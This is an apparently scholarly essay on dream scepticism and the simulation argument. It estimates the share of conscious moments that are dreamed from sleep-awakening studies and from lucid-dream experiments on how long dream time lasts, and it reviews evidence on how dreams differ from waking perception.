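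This count makes Sommers's objection look strongest, but it compares very unequal things. On Westerhoff's figures, each of the four dreams lasts 24 minutes, while a person is awake for about a million times as long over a lifetime. Dividing waking life into episodes as well doesn't solve the problem. If each waking day counts as one episode, there are four dreams to every day, and someone who divided their credence evenly among episodes would be 80% sure that they were dreaming. If they counted the morning and the afternoon separately, their credence would fall to 67%. But how confident they should be of being awake can't depend on how they choose to divide the day.

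Moments of experience avoid this problem because they are all equally long. They also suit the Now Dreaming doubt, which is about the present moment. For simulation, counting moments gives the same answer as counting people, as long as simulated and unsimulated people have equally long lives. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) restates the simulation argument in a similar way, dividing the number of simulated human mind-states by the number of all human mind-states, simulated and real. It calls this the naive estimate, since simulated histories would differ from real ones and most simulated mind-states would have no exact double in real history. Bostrom also speaks of "observer-moments" when he considers simulations that include only a few prominent people in full detail.

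Let $d$ be the number of dreaming moments in a life. On Westerhoff's figures the number of waking moments is $10d$. Simulated people then have $10dN_s$ waking moments between them, and all people together have $d(N_0+N_s)$ dreaming moments. Simulated waking is more common than dreaming when

$$10dN_s > d(N_0+N_s), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad 9N_s > N_0, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{N_s}{N_0} > \frac{1}{9}.$$

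With one simulated person for every nine unsimulated people, the simulated people's waking experience takes up as much time in total as all dreaming. If simulated people come to outnumber everyone else, as Bostrom's third alternative says, their waking experience will far exceed all dreaming. A critic who counts whole dreams and a defender who counts seconds of experience can therefore reach opposite results even if they agree on all the facts about sleep and simulation.

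### Simulated people may dream too

It would be a mistake to treat dreaming and being simulated as rivals for the same share of probability. A simulated person who sleeps as we do is sometimes both simulated and dreaming. An ancestor simulation that copied human history faithfully would have to include people's nights, and what they said about them at breakfast. All conscious moments therefore fall into four groups, whose shares depend on how many simulated people there are:

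| Simulated people per unsimulated person | Unsimulated, awake | Unsimulated, dreaming | Simulated, awake | Simulated, dreaming | All dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 1/9 | 81.8% | 8.2% | 9.1% | 0.9% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 45.5% | 4.5% | 45.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 0.01% | 90.8% | 9.1% | 9.1% |

The last column never changes. Every person, simulated or not, contributes $d$ dreaming moments out of $11d$, so the population cancels:

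$$\frac{d(N_0+N_s)}{11d(N_0+N_s)} = \frac{1}{11}$$

This largely answers Sommers's objection, which suggests that anyone who accepts the simulation argument must also accept that they are probably dreaming. Counted by moments, the same reasoning gives a credence of about 9% in dreaming, however many simulations there are. That is uncomfortably high, but far below one half. Even if people dreamt through all eight hours of sleep, dreams would make up only a third of their conscious moments. Reaching a half would require either Plato's equal division of the day between sleep and waking, with every minute of sleep spent dreaming, or dreams that contained several times as much experience per second as waking life.

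Because the share is constant, the count for dreams also doesn't depend on the dispute about substrate independence. It stays at one in eleven whether there are no simulated people or trillions. The figure for simulation depends almost entirely on that dispute. For someone who accepts the doubter's 1% that Chalmers proposes, and who thinks there are no simulated people otherwise, the bare count makes dreaming about nine times as probable as being simulated. Chalmers's own credence in simulation, which Godfrey-Smith quotes as "at least 25 percent or so", makes being simulated nearly three times as probable as dreaming. These comparisons leave out how closely dreams and simulations resemble the experience in question, which could change them greatly.

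Sommers notes that simulators dream too, but this makes little difference to the share of dreams. If simulators sleep as we do and their experience is like ours, they add waking and dreaming moments in the usual proportion. The share would rise if their waking lives were so strange that we could rule out being awake as one of them, while some of their dreams were about lives like ours, because only those dreams would be counted. But if there were as many simulators as other people, and they dreamed as much as we do and spent one per cent of their dreaming time on lives like ours, the share would rise only from 9.1% to 9.2%.

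The result could change substantially if simulated people sleep differently from unsimulated people. Simulators might save computing power by skipping the nights and giving people vague memories of having dreamt. With 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated one, dreams would then make up only about 0.01% of all conscious moments. A large number of simulations would then be a reason to be *more* confident of being awake, though within a simulation.

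### Whether cheap illusions outnumber costly realities

Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, give a more general reason to expect generated worlds to be common. They argue that, of the many worlds that could produce a given observation, those that do so with the simplest or least computation will be the most numerous. They call this "Occam's razor for simulations". They define a simulation broadly, as a world that provides the same observations as another with less computation than the observer expects. This definition doesn't require a simulator, so a dream can qualify.

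Turchin and colleagues draw their evidence from everyday life. Most people have seen nuclear explosions only on film, and they see more beautiful houses in photographs than in person. People win a million dollars in a lottery much more often in dreams than in reality, they say, so someone who seems to have won should suspect they are dreaming. They admit exceptions such as the sun, which people still see more often in the sky than in pictures. They expect the share of illusions to grow as computing gets cheaper.

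The same reasoning favours small simulations, which cover only a few minutes, one room or one person. Turchin and colleagues estimate that simulating every atom in the observable universe in real time might take more than 10^80 operations per second, while one human mind might need between 10^15 and 10^20. Bostrom likewise says that simulators with a fixed amount of computing power could run vastly more simplified simulations than comprehensive ones. If experiences that need less computation are more common, we are more likely to be in a dream or a small simulation than in a simulation of all human history.

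The everyday examples support this less than they appear to. Someone who watches a nuclear explosion in a cinema is a real person and usually knows they are in a cinema. The example shows that pictures of rare events outnumber the events, but not that deceived observers outnumber undeceived ones, as a simulation argument requires. The examples also work best for things that are rare or expensive. Sitting in a chair and reading is more like seeing the sun, because people probably do it far more often awake than in dreams.

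Simulations that take fewer resources to run also won't necessarily be more numerous. If simulators devote resources $B$ to a kind of simulation that takes $c$ to run, they get $n = B/c$ simulations. Lowering $c$ raises $n$ only if $B$ doesn't fall by the same proportion or more, and $B$ depends on what the simulators want. A simulator who wants to know how civilisations develop can't learn it from a million copies of a single room. Bostrom is right about how many simplified simulations a fixed amount of resources would allow, but we would still need a reason to think that anyone would run them.

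Some of the computational saving also comes from counting people rather than moments of experience. Turchin and colleagues conclude that short simulations should be more numerous than long ones. But a simulation that takes little computation because it lasts only an hour also contains only an hour of experience. It would take about 409,000 such simulations, each with one person awake inside, to equal the waking hours of one 70-year life. Short simulations look overwhelmingly common if we count people, but counting moments removes any advantage they get from being short. Leaving out distant galaxies is different, since it reduces the computation without reducing anyone's experience.

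Even small simulations may require a lot of computation. Chalmers points out that their inhabitants need detailed memories of people and places outside the simulation, and that something has to generate these memories. If a simulation contained only New York, a resident who returned from San Francisco would need memories of the trip, and producing them might require a detailed model of San Francisco. Turchin and colleagues suggest that simulators could prepare a set of false memories once and reuse it in many short runs. Schwitzgebel thinks copying people from a template may be at least as easy as growing them slowly in a large world. Copying would reduce the computation needed for memories in each run, but it would help less with a whole day of phone calls and fresh news, because someone or something would still have to produce the callers' replies and the news.

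The simulations that use the least computation might contain no conscious beings. Turchin and colleagues note that if consciousness takes extra computation and serves no purpose for the simulators, most simulated figures might behave like people without experiencing anything. They would not count as simulated people, and being conscious would be evidence of *not* being simulated. Godfrey-Smith's doubts lead to a similar conclusion, since he thinks simulated minds take few resources only if software running on ordinary computers can be conscious.

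Turchin and colleagues also consider weighting each mind by the energy its computation uses, which would undo their own argument. The weighting addresses a problem with counting minds. If a computer running a mind could be split lengthwise into two computers, each running the same mind on half the energy, the count would double although nothing seems to have been added. They observe that simulated minds could still dominate under this weighting: if each used a millionth of the energy of a brain but there were a billion of them for every brain, they would outweigh brains by a thousand to one. But if $n$ simulations use energy $c$ each, their total weight is $nc$, which is the energy budget $B$. Reducing the energy per simulation would increase their number and reduce the weight of each by the same factor, so simulations that use little energy would be no more probable than those that use a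 lot. For the rest of their analysis, they set this weighting aside and assume that probability is proportional to the number of runs.

Dreams are the clearest example of experiences that take few resources to produce but are still limited in number. They need almost no extra energy, because the sleeper's brain has to keep running anyway. Yet cheaper computing will not produce more of them, since each person has one brain and limited hours of sleep. Simulated people may need far more resources than dreams, or may be impossible, but if they are possible, their number can grow for as long as somebody is willing to build more computers.

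## Whether dreams are experienced and how long they last

The estimate that one conscious moment in eleven belongs to a dream assumes that people have experiences while they sleep, and that those experiences last about as long as the sleep that produces them. Some philosophers have denied that sleepers experience anything. If they are right, no conscious moments belong to dreams, and anyone having an experience can conclude that they are not dreaming.

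### Malcolm's argument from sound sleep

In 1956, in reply to Descartes, Malcolm made the best-known argument that dreams are not experienced. He claimed that if a person is conscious in any way, "it logically follows that he is not sound asleep". He concluded that a sleeper cannot mistake a dream for waking life, because to someone sound asleep "things cannot even seem".

Windt (2013), in *Reporting dream experience*, traces the argument to a theory of meaning that Malcolm took from Wittgenstein, on which the criteria people use to apply a word wholly determine its meaning. We say that people are asleep because they lie still, breathe regularly and do not react to noises, and that they dreamt because they report a dream when they wake. Malcolm thought that someone who talks in their sleep is partly awake, so he would not accept behaviour during the night as a further criterion, which left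 the waking report as the only criterion for dreaming.

Malcolm rejected the common assumption that a dream report describes thoughts and feelings from the night. He argued that someone who climbed a mountain in a dream did not climb one while asleep, and that someone who had certain feelings in a dream need not have had them while asleep either. Sutton, in *Dreaming*, points out that Malcolm did not equate dreams with waking reports, though readers have consistently taken him to deny that dreams are experiences during sleep. By 1959 his main target was sleep research. William Dement and Nathaniel Kleitman had proposed using REM sleep to tell when people dream and for how long, and Malcolm objected that they had changed the concept of dreaming.

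The comparison between feeling fear in a dream and climbing a mountain in one is weaker than it looks. We know that the sleeper stayed in bed and so didn't climb a mountain. But fear seems to require only a mind, and the two sides disagree about whether the sleeper's mind was active.

Malcolm's critics mostly attacked his theory of meaning. Hilary Putnam said that a dictionary-maker would notice the logical connection between being a pediatrician and being a doctor, but would find no such connection between dreams and waking impressions. Charles Chihara and Jerry Fodor argued that we can justify a claim without a criterion that settles it with certainty, by showing that it belongs to a simple and plausible explanation that predicts well. On this view, researchers may use eye movements as evidence of dreaming without redefining the word. *Malcolm on dreaming* (1971), a thesis from the University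 of British Columbia, adds that a sleeper, like a stoic, may have experiences without showing any sign of them.

Thomas Nagel's reply to Malcolm matters most for the dream argument. Nagel said that even if Malcolm had shown that nobody can have "experiences" while asleep, he would have shown something about how we use that word, not that nothing goes on in our minds while we dream. Descartes worries that he may be in a state where there seems to be a fire and there is none. That worry remains even if Malcolm is right that the state can't be called sound sleep.

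### Dreams as memories made on waking

In 1861 the French scholar Alfred Maury described a long dream about the French Revolution that ended with his execution at the guillotine. He then woke to find that a piece of his bed had fallen on his neck. The dream had led up to a blow he could not have foreseen, so Maury concluded that his mind had created all of it at the moment of waking.

*Time for actions in lucid dreams* (Erlacher, Schädlich and colleagues, 2014) describes the logician Edmond Goblot's 1896 proposal that all the dreams people remember occur while they are waking up. It also reports that a researcher named Hall looked for support in dreams that one person had recorded over two years, and found that outside stimuli and hunger sometimes appeared in them. Hall admitted that this proved little, since such stimuli may be present all night.

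In 1976 Daniel Dennett suggested that dreams might not be experienced at all, even at the moment of waking. On the ordinary view, the brain composes a dream, presents it to the sleeper, and stores it in memory. Dennett's cassette theory leaves out the presentation. An unconscious process composes the dream, and the brain inserts it into memory on waking, like a cassette into a player. The sleeper would then wake and seem to remember an experience they never had.

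Dennett offered this strange theory, without claiming it was true, to show that memories of dreams cannot rule it out, since a person with an inserted memory would feel exactly like a person with a genuine one. Unlike Malcolm, Dennett thought that whether dreams are experienced was an empirical question, and that only a good theory of the sleeping brain could answer it.

A dream would last about a second if Maury was right, and no time at all if the cassette theory is right. The cassette theory would remove the Now Dreaming doubt, but it would give people more reason to doubt that the last hour happened, because it implies that they often wake with detailed memories of events they never experienced, even in a dream.

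### What people report when researchers wake them

In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Kleitman questioned sleepers 27 times during rapid eye movements (REM) and were told detailed dreams 20 times. A larger, later study found dreams after 80% of awakenings from REM sleep but only 7% of those from non-REM sleep. Non-REM sleep has three stages: N1 (falling asleep), N2 (light sleep) and N3 (deep sleep). The two studies encouraged the belief that people dream only in REM sleep, and Westerhoff's estimate relies on that belief.

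Later studies found much higher rates of recall from non-REM sleep. Tore Nielsen reviewed 35 awakening studies in 2000 and found average recall rates of 81.9% for REM sleep and 43% for non-REM sleep. The non-REM rate reached about 60% in the 1990s. One likely reason, according to Stucky (2025) in *We are the Sensors of Consciousness!*, is that the psychologist David Foulkes had begun to ask people what was going through their minds, where earlier researchers had asked what they were dreaming. People who would not call a passing thought a dream could now report it.

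Stucky also reviewed 69 newer studies, from 2000 to 2024. Wong, Herzog and colleagues (2025), in *A dream EEG and mentation database*, pooled 20 sets of sleep recordings and reports from 505 people and 2,643 awakenings, and broke down 1,550 of the awakenings by sleep stage. The table shows how often people could recall something specific:

| | REM | N1 | N2 | N3 | All non-REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
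| Nielsen, 35 studies | 81.9% | | | | 43% |
| Stucky, 69 studies | 83.4% | 84.9% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 59.5% |
| Wong and colleagues, 1,550 awakenings | 81% | 88% | 56% | 48% | 59% |

The last two rows agree closely, but they share some experiments, so they are not independent. *The influence of intentions on dream content* reports similar figures from a small separate experiment, in which people recalled dreams after 51 of 59 awakenings from REM sleep and 35 of 58 from N2.

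These are rates of recall, as *What about dreams?* stresses, and people may forget an experience before they can report it. Stucky found that calling sleepers by name produced more reports than an alarm did, about 20 percentage points more in non-REM sleep. He takes this as a sign that many people who report nothing have forgotten a dream, since the way they are woken can't affect whether they had already been dreaming.

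Michalak, Marzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Immersive NREM2 dreaming preserves subjective sleep depth*, looked more closely at people who recall nothing. They woke 44 adults from N2 sleep a total of 1,024 times. The sleepers recalled some content 432 times, and 364 times they felt sure they had experienced something but couldn't say what. They reported no experience the other 228 times, but when the researchers asked further, about half of these reports involved a bare sense of being present or of time passing.

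No count of awakenings measures total dream time directly. We can estimate it by assuming that if 43% of awakenings from non-REM sleep produce a report, people spend 43% of that sleep dreaming. Westerhoff's eight-hour night contains 5,760 seconds of REM sleep and 23,040 seconds of non-REM sleep. Nielsen's averages then give

$$0.819 \times 5{,}760 + 0.43 \times 23{,}040 \approx 14{,}600 \text{ seconds},$$

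or about four hours of dreaming a night. Added to 57,600 waking seconds, that makes dreams about one conscious moment in five. With Stucky's averages the total is just over five hours, and the share is nearly one in four.

This assumption could make the estimate too high, if people report dreams that ended some minutes before they woke, or too low, if they forget dreams that were still going on. The estimate also depends on what counts as a dream. Wong and colleagues include any experience that people recall from sleep, even a bare thought, and Sutton notes that non-REM dreams are generally less intense and more thought-like than REM dreams. If only half of non-REM reports described anything like a scene, Nielsen's averages would give a share of one in seven. A person who seems to be looking at a page in a lit room has reason to count only scene-like dreams, though Michalak and colleagues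 found that N2 dreams also become more immersive as the night goes on.

### Signals from inside a dream

Since all these reports come after waking, a defender of the cassette theory can accept them all. Wong and colleagues found that brain activity in the last 30 seconds of sleep helps to predict whether a person will report an experience. Given one awakening with a report and one without, their best method would tell which was which about 70% of the time for REM sleep and about 59% for non-REM sleep. But an unconscious composing process might produce the same brain activity, so more direct evidence has to come from the sleeper during the dream.

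Lucid dreams, in which the dreamer knows they are dreaming, make this possible. Nearly all the muscles go limp in REM sleep, but the eyes still move. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Keith Hearne and Stephen LaBerge separately showed that lucid dreamers could signal with eye movements agreed on beforehand, such as right-left-right-left, while instruments recorded both the movements and the sleep. The dreamers confirmed afterwards that they had been lucid and given the signal. In *How sleeping minds decide*, lucid dreamers signalled with their facial muscles instead, by frowning and then smiling, and the signals again agreed closely with what they said on waking.

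Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, asked dreamers questions they could not have prepared for. One participant in a lucid dream heard "8 minus 6" and answered within three seconds by moving his eyes left and right twice. Across four laboratories and 36 people, the researchers made 158 attempts during lucid dreams that the dreamer had signalled. They got a correct answer in 18.4% of attempts, a wrong one in 3.2% and an unclear one in 17.7%. Most attempts got no response. In 379 attempts during REM sleep with no sign of lucidity, they got one correct answer.

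According to the recordings, some sleepers later misremembered the sum they had received or the answer they had given. This supports part of Dennett's case, because it shows that a dream report can be wrong about what happened in the dream. But it also counts against his theory, because the researchers could find the mismatch only if something had happened during sleep for the report to get wrong.

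Another kind of evidence comes from people with REM sleep behaviour disorder, who keep their muscle tone in REM sleep. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may run or fight off an attacker in their sleep, and the dreams they report afterwards often match what they did.

Windt, who wrote before the experiments with sums, showed how a determined sceptic could reply to the older evidence. The sceptic could say that the unconscious process that produces the dream story might also move the eyes and limbs, or that perhaps lucid dreams and acted-out dreams are experiences but ordinary ones are not. At least one study suggests that lucid dreaming is a mixture of sleep and waking. Windt concludes that no finding could settle the matter for someone who gives dream reports no weight, but that we are justified in trusting reports given straight after waking because the assumption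 that they are trustworthy best explains the evidence.

Konkoly and colleagues' results make the sceptic's position harder to defend. The composing process would have to understand a spoken question, work out the answer and signal it, all without experience. Someone could make the same claim about a waking person doing a sum, and Dennett himself later extended his doubts to memories of waking life. The case for ordinary dreams is less direct, because ordinary dreamers hardly ever answer. But they give similar reports when they wake from the same stage of sleep, and it would be odd if only those who realised they were dreaming had experienced anything.

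### How fast time passes in a dream

In the film *Inception*, a dreamer experiences an hour in five minutes of sleep. If real dreams worked like that, a person could experience more in a night's dreams than in the day before.

Dement and Kleitman tested ordinary dreams by waking people either 5 or 15 minutes after REM sleep began and asking which it had been. The sleepers were right in 92 of 111 cases (83%), and longer periods of REM sleep tended to produce longer reports. We would have no reason to expect these results if dreams arose at the moment of waking. The cassette theory could still explain them if a process that runs longer produces a longer story.

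Lucid dreamers can mark the beginning and end of an action with their eyes. In a pilot study, LaBerge trained people to count off ten seconds ("one thousand and one, one thousand and two") and found that they took about as long in a lucid dream as when awake. Westerhoff reports an average of thirteen seconds for estimated ten-second intervals in both states. Daniel Erlacher and Michael Schredl later found that counting took about the same time in both, but that squats took about 40% longer in a dream. Erlacher and colleagues followed this up with three tasks:

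| Task | People | Awake | In a lucid dream | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting to 10, 20 and 30 | 5 | 50.3 seconds | 64.0 seconds | 27% |
| Walking 10, 20 and 30 steps | 7 | 37.7 seconds | 57.5 seconds | 52% |
| A short gymnastics routine | 8 | 6.6 seconds | 8.1 seconds | 23% |

With so few people, the difference for counting could easily be due to chance. The researchers also had to discard 16 of 37 recorded dreams. In one of these, a forward roll "lasted almost eternally" and the whole routine took 14.8 seconds instead of 5.6. They suggest that movement may take longer because the dreamer gets no feedback from the muscles, or because the brain works more slowly in REM sleep.

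None of this supports the idea that dreams squeeze hours into minutes. If anything, less happens per second in dreams than in waking life. If experience slowed as much as walking did, dreams' share in the REM-only count would fall from one in eleven to about one in sixteen. But a slow walk may contain just as much experience per second as a quick one, so the case for reducing the share is weak. The main contrary result comes from the researcher Moiseeva, who found that time in very emotional or bizarre dreams could seem to run many times faster than the clock, sometimes a hundred times faster.

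### How a short dream can seem to span years

Dreamers may feel that years have passed without having experienced years of anything. *Dreams Don't Matter Morally* quotes LaBerge and Howard Rheingold, who compare this to a "stage trick". A character on stage turns out the light as the clock strikes midnight, and after a few dark moments turns off an alarm in the morning light. The audience accepts that a night has passed. A dreamer likewise accepts the jump without living through the time in between.

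A false memory can do the same without any jump. The essay suggests that the dreamer immediately has the state of mind of someone who has lived through the years, and compares this with the old sceptical idea that God might have created the world a second ago, complete with every sign of a long past. Someone who dreams for two minutes about leaving prison after ten years experiences only the two minutes and falsely believes that the ten years happened.

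This also suggests that Maury may have dreamed only a few seconds on the scaffold, with an apparent memory of a trial and the events before it. That would have left him with the same story in the morning, without his mind having to produce a whole revolution at the moment the bed hit his neck. Moiseeva's result may have a similar explanation, because a dream full of jumps would seem to cover far more time than it took.

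### Are dreams too short to be a model of a life?

A dream can seem an absurd model for a life because it lasts minutes rather than decades. Someone who has been awake since breakfast and remembers the forty years before that may feel that no dream could be like their waking life.

Counting in moments already accounts for the shortness of dreams, which lowers the share of moments that are dreamed. Shortness gives no further reason to think that *this* moment is not part of a dream, since a moment in a short dream can come with apparent memories of a long life. At any given instant, the forty years are present only as memories, and the prisoner in the two-minute dream also has apparent memories.

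The longer an experience continues, the less likely it seems to be a dream. Suppose again that people have four dreams a night, each lasting 24 minutes, so the odds that a given moment is part of a dream are 1 to 10. A dreamer at a random point in such a dream has an even chance of dreaming for another 12 minutes, while a waking person has almost a 99% chance of staying awake that long. After 12 more unbroken minutes, the odds of dreaming therefore fall to about 1 to 20, and after 24 minutes they fall to zero.

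But Hobbes's objection to the coherence test applies here too, since a dream could supply a false memory of having waited. The value of the test depends on how often dreams contain such memories. If apparent memories of having just waited half an hour are a hundred times rarer among dreaming moments than among waking ones, having one lowers the odds of dreaming from 1:10 to 1:1,000. If they are equally common in both, the odds stay the same. The awakening studies do not supply this figure, but such memories are probably rare in dreams, since a dream would have to include a particular memory of sitting through the wait as well as a sense that time has passed. The reply from shortness therefore has some force against the Now Dreaming doubt.

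This argument has much less force against the Always Dreaming doubt. A lifelong dream would not end after 24 minutes, so another uneventful hour is just as likely in one as in waking life. Citing the evidence that dreams are short does not help either, because that evidence, like all sleep research, rests on the assumption that people are sometimes awake.

The dreams that researchers have timed ended within the night, so the fact that dreams are common is no reason to take the idea of a lifelong dream seriously. Dreams show that people can accept a false past for a few minutes, but they are not examples of anyone living through decades of connected experience in a generated world.

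An ancestor simulation would include the earlier decades of people's lives in full, so they could have real memories of their simulated past. They could wait all their lives without learning whether they were simulated, while people in a small, hour-long simulation might learn something by waiting to see whether it ended.

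## How dreams differ from waking experience

Counting conscious moments treats them all alike, but people who feel confident that they are awake usually say that dreams are hazier or stranger than their present experience. Researchers have tested several such differences, and some distinguish dreaming from waking much better than others.

### Sight, sound and touch

Dreams look more like waking life than people tend to assume. In the early 1990s Allan Rechtschaffen and Cheryl Buchignani woke people in a laboratory and asked them which of more than 100 photographs, varying in features such as colour saturation and lighting, best matched their dream. Valli and Revonsuo (2009), in *Sleep*, report that people most often picked the unaltered photograph, followed by ones with only slight changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same experiment as evidence that dream images have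 weaker colours, less background detail and poorer focus. Both descriptions can be right if the typical dream looks normal and most of the exceptions look worse. About one dream in five lacks colour, but waking people also see only shades of grey in very dim light.

How often people report sounds in dreams depends on how researchers ask. *Dreaming as mind wandering* puts vision in 100% of dream reports and hearing in about 57%. Fosse and Larøi (2020), in *Quantifying auditory impressions in dreams*, told 13 people to pay particular attention to sounds, and the participants reported sounds in 93.9% of their dreams on average. Van der Heijden, Thevis and colleagues (2024), in *Sensational Dreams*, asked directly about each sense and collected 3,476 diary entries. Vision was the most common, followed by hearing and touch, and people seldom reported smells or tastes. Waking life is not much different,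 since people also go for hours without noticing a smell.

Eye movements provide evidence that doesn't depend on people's descriptions of their dreams. LaBerge and colleagues found that people's eyes follow a moving object smoothly when they see it and when they watch it in a lucid dream, but not when they imagine it. So at a single instant, a dream can look and sound much like waking life.

### Reading a line twice

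A second look at a page may be more useful than the first for telling a dream from waking experience. When a waking person looks back at the page, the words are still there, whereas a dreaming brain has to produce the same words twice with nothing outside to copy from. The philosopher Alva Noë has suggested that dreams lack the detail and stability of waking perception because the dreamer has no surroundings to interact with.

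People who practise lucid dreaming test whether they are dreaming by rereading a line of text after looking away, or by pressing a light switch to see whether the room gets brighter. They often report that the words change or that the light doesn't work. But they already suspect that they are dreaming and are looking for inconsistencies, so their reports don't show how often text would change in an ordinary dream. The philosopher Melanie Rosen thinks that many dreams do reproduce the experience of dealing with a stable world, including visually searching it. The Stanford Encyclopedia cautions that researchers may know too little about such subtle activities to say whether dreams typically copy them.

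A line of text that changes on a second reading is a good sign of dreaming, but one that stays the same is weaker evidence of being awake, since a few words in a dream might stay the same for two glances. Reading at all may be better evidence. Valli and Revonsuo list reading, writing, calculating and using a computer among the activities that hardly ever appear in dreams, although people spend hours a day on them. Descartes would therefore have had better evidence of being awake if he had read the piece of paper in his hands. These activities are still possible in dreams, as lucid dreamers showed by doing sums for Konkoly and colleagues.

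The philosopher Daniel Gregory proposes a different test, which is to try to picture something else. A person looking at an office can also picture a forest, but nobody seems able to picture an office and, separately, a forest at the same time. On the imagination model, dreaming is a kind of imagining, without real perceptions or beliefs. If so, a dreamer who seems to see an office should be unable to picture a forest as well. LaBerge's eye recordings complicate this test, because they suggest that seeing something in a dream differs from imagining it in at least one respect.

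### How strange dreams are

Researchers usually measure a dream's strangeness by breaking the dream report into elements and asking judges to mark each one. In *Bizarreness of Lucid and Non-lucid Dream*, two judges sorted elements into 14 kinds, such as persons, places and actions, and decided whether each was bizarre. They never agreed on 5.4% of the elements. For the rest, their first verdicts on bizarreness matched 92.1% of the time.

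In 1995 Antti Revonsuo and Christina Salmivalli compared the number of bizarre elements in dreams with the number of ordinary elements of the same kinds. Most elements were ordinary. The bizarre ones were more often incongruous (out of place) than vague or discontinuous (suddenly appearing or vanishing).

Manuela Kirberg and Windt have since compared dreams with mind wandering, the drifting thoughts people have while awake. Petrova (2026) writes in *Dreams and daydreams share unexpected patterns of bizarreness* that 21 people recorded a dream and an episode of mind wandering each day, producing 379 reports. About half of the dream reports contained many strange elements, compared with a third of the mind-wandering reports. But judges marked about 8% of the individual elements in dreams as bizarre, and 9% of those in mind wandering.

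The two results fit together because people gave longer descriptions of their dreams. If 8% of elements are bizarre and they occur at random, the chance that a report with $n$ elements contains at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.92^n,$$

which is 57% for a report with 10 elements and 96% for one with 40. A long dream can therefore be almost certain to contain something odd even if nearly everything in it is ordinary. This may also help to explain why estimates of the share of dream reports with bizarre or impossible elements range from 32% to 71%, though *Dreaming as mind wandering* puts the spread down mainly to different ways of scoring. It also describes an earlier study of 12 people that found bizarre elements about twice as common in dreams as in waking fantasy, so the near tie between 8% and 9% may not hold up in larger groups.

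Kirberg (2022) argues that spontaneous thought is bizarre when little constrains it, whether we are asleep or awake, and that bizarreness is not a defect of dreams. Rosen has criticised the assumption that bizarreness pervades dreams and sets them apart from waking experience. Domhoff (2007) argues, partly from journals that people kept for years, that dreams are usually not bizarre.

*Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams* (Elce, Bontempi and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent comparison of dreams and waking experience, found a wide gap between the two. The researchers collected 1,687 dream reports and 1,679 waking reports from 207 Italian adults. Three language models scored every report from 1 to 9 on 16 features, and the researchers used the median score. The models' scores matched those of human judges about as closely as the judges' scores matched one another.

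The table shows some of the differences. The last column shows how often a random dream report would score higher than a random waking report, estimated from the study's effect sizes and assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Feature | Dream score minus waking score | Chance that the dream report scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Bizarreness | +2.85 | 91% |
| Details of the surroundings | +1.40 | 80% |
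| Visual experience | +1.52 | 78% |
| Changes of setting | +1.29 | 76% |
| Hearing | +0.42 | 58% |
| References to time | −1.20 | 31% |
| Abstract thought or reasoning | −1.77 | 20% |

Elce and colleagues' results don't show that dreamers see more than waking people do, because they mostly compared dreams with waking thought, as Kirberg and Windt did, and not with waking perception. For the waking reports, a daily text message asked participants to record the last experience that had been going through their minds. Someone standing in a kitchen worrying about money would probably report the worry and leave out the kitchen.

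The difference between imagining something impossible and seeming to see it matters a great deal for dream scepticism. Someone who daydreams about a fire-breathing dog can still see the ordinary room around them. Kirberg and Windt's results are good evidence that people have odd ideas when awake too, but seeming to see something impossible remains a strong sign of dreaming. The absence of anything impossible is a much weaker sign of being awake, because most of what people see in dreams is possible.

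### People, places and memories

People are odder than most other things in dreams. Revonsuo and Tarkko found that about half of the human characters in dreams were bizarre. Two-thirds of these were bizarre only because they were in the wrong context, and the rest were distorted in themselves. So only about one dream character in six would have seemed wrong to someone who knew nothing about the dreamer's life. To notice the others, the dreamer would have to remember, for example, that a friend lives abroad or that a grandmother is dead.

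People and places change differently in dreams than in mind wandering. Kirberg and Windt found that sudden jumps were about twice as frequent in mind wandering as in dreams. Only the dreams contained characters who were two people at once, or gradual transformations, such as a friend slowly turning into a coworker, and neither occurs in waking perception. Seeing a friend stay the same person for an hour is therefore better evidence of being awake than seeing a friend look normal at one moment.

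In one sense, memory clearly connects dreams with the rest of life, although Descartes based his coherence test on the claim that it never does. For *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams*, Wamsley (2022) woke 48 students repeatedly during the night and asked them in the morning where their dreams had come from. Of the 374 reports that had any content, the students traced 53.5% to a specific past event. One student had dreamt of some people in a house, one of whom might have been Jennifer Aniston, and remembered seeing a news story earlier in the day that mentioned her. Nearly three-quarters of these reports came from the first moments of sleep, so the figure may differ for long dreams later in the night.

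A dream can draw on memory without including any memory of how the dreamer arrived in the scene. Wamsley notes that dreams almost never replay a whole past event, and Kahn (2019), in *Reactions to Dream Content*, observes that they may combine people and places from different times as if all were present. According to Valli and Revonsuo, dreamers are often confused about the time and place, and may have friends or relatives who don't exist. *Consciousness across Sleep and Wake* points out that waking memory is patchy too. Still, waking people can usually say how they came to be in a room. Descartes was right that this is a large difference, though it is less absolute than he claimed.

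### Locke's furnace

Locke thought that no dream could copy the pain of being in a fire. He invited anyone who suspected that life was a dream to put a hand into a glassmaker's furnace, and predicted that the person would be "wakened into a certainty greater than he could wish". Several later philosophers have similarly argued that if dream pain does not feel like real pain, a pinch that hurts shows that one is awake.

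*Dreaming as mind wandering* reports that pain appears in about 1% of dream reports or less. This is surprising given how often dreams involve danger. Valli and Revonsuo say that about two-thirds of dreams contain some threat to the dreamer or people close to them, and that almost half contain aggression, which usually involves the dreamer, more often as the victim. Some of this aggression isn't physical, and dreamers may escape before anyone hurts them. Even so, many dreamed injuries are probably painless, which supports Locke.

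The rarity of pain in dreams wasn't enough for him, however, because he wanted certainty. Dreams do sometimes include pain, so a painful pinch could be part of one. It might still be good evidence of being awake. To judge how good, we would need to know how often pinches hurt in dreams. The 1% figure doesn't measure this, because it covers all dreams, including those in which nothing happens that would hurt. Someone who pinches themselves in a dream may also expect it to hurt, and that expectation could be enough to cause the pain.

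Pain is also some evidence that a person is awake, but its absence is almost no evidence that they are dreaming, since waking people are comfortable most of the time.

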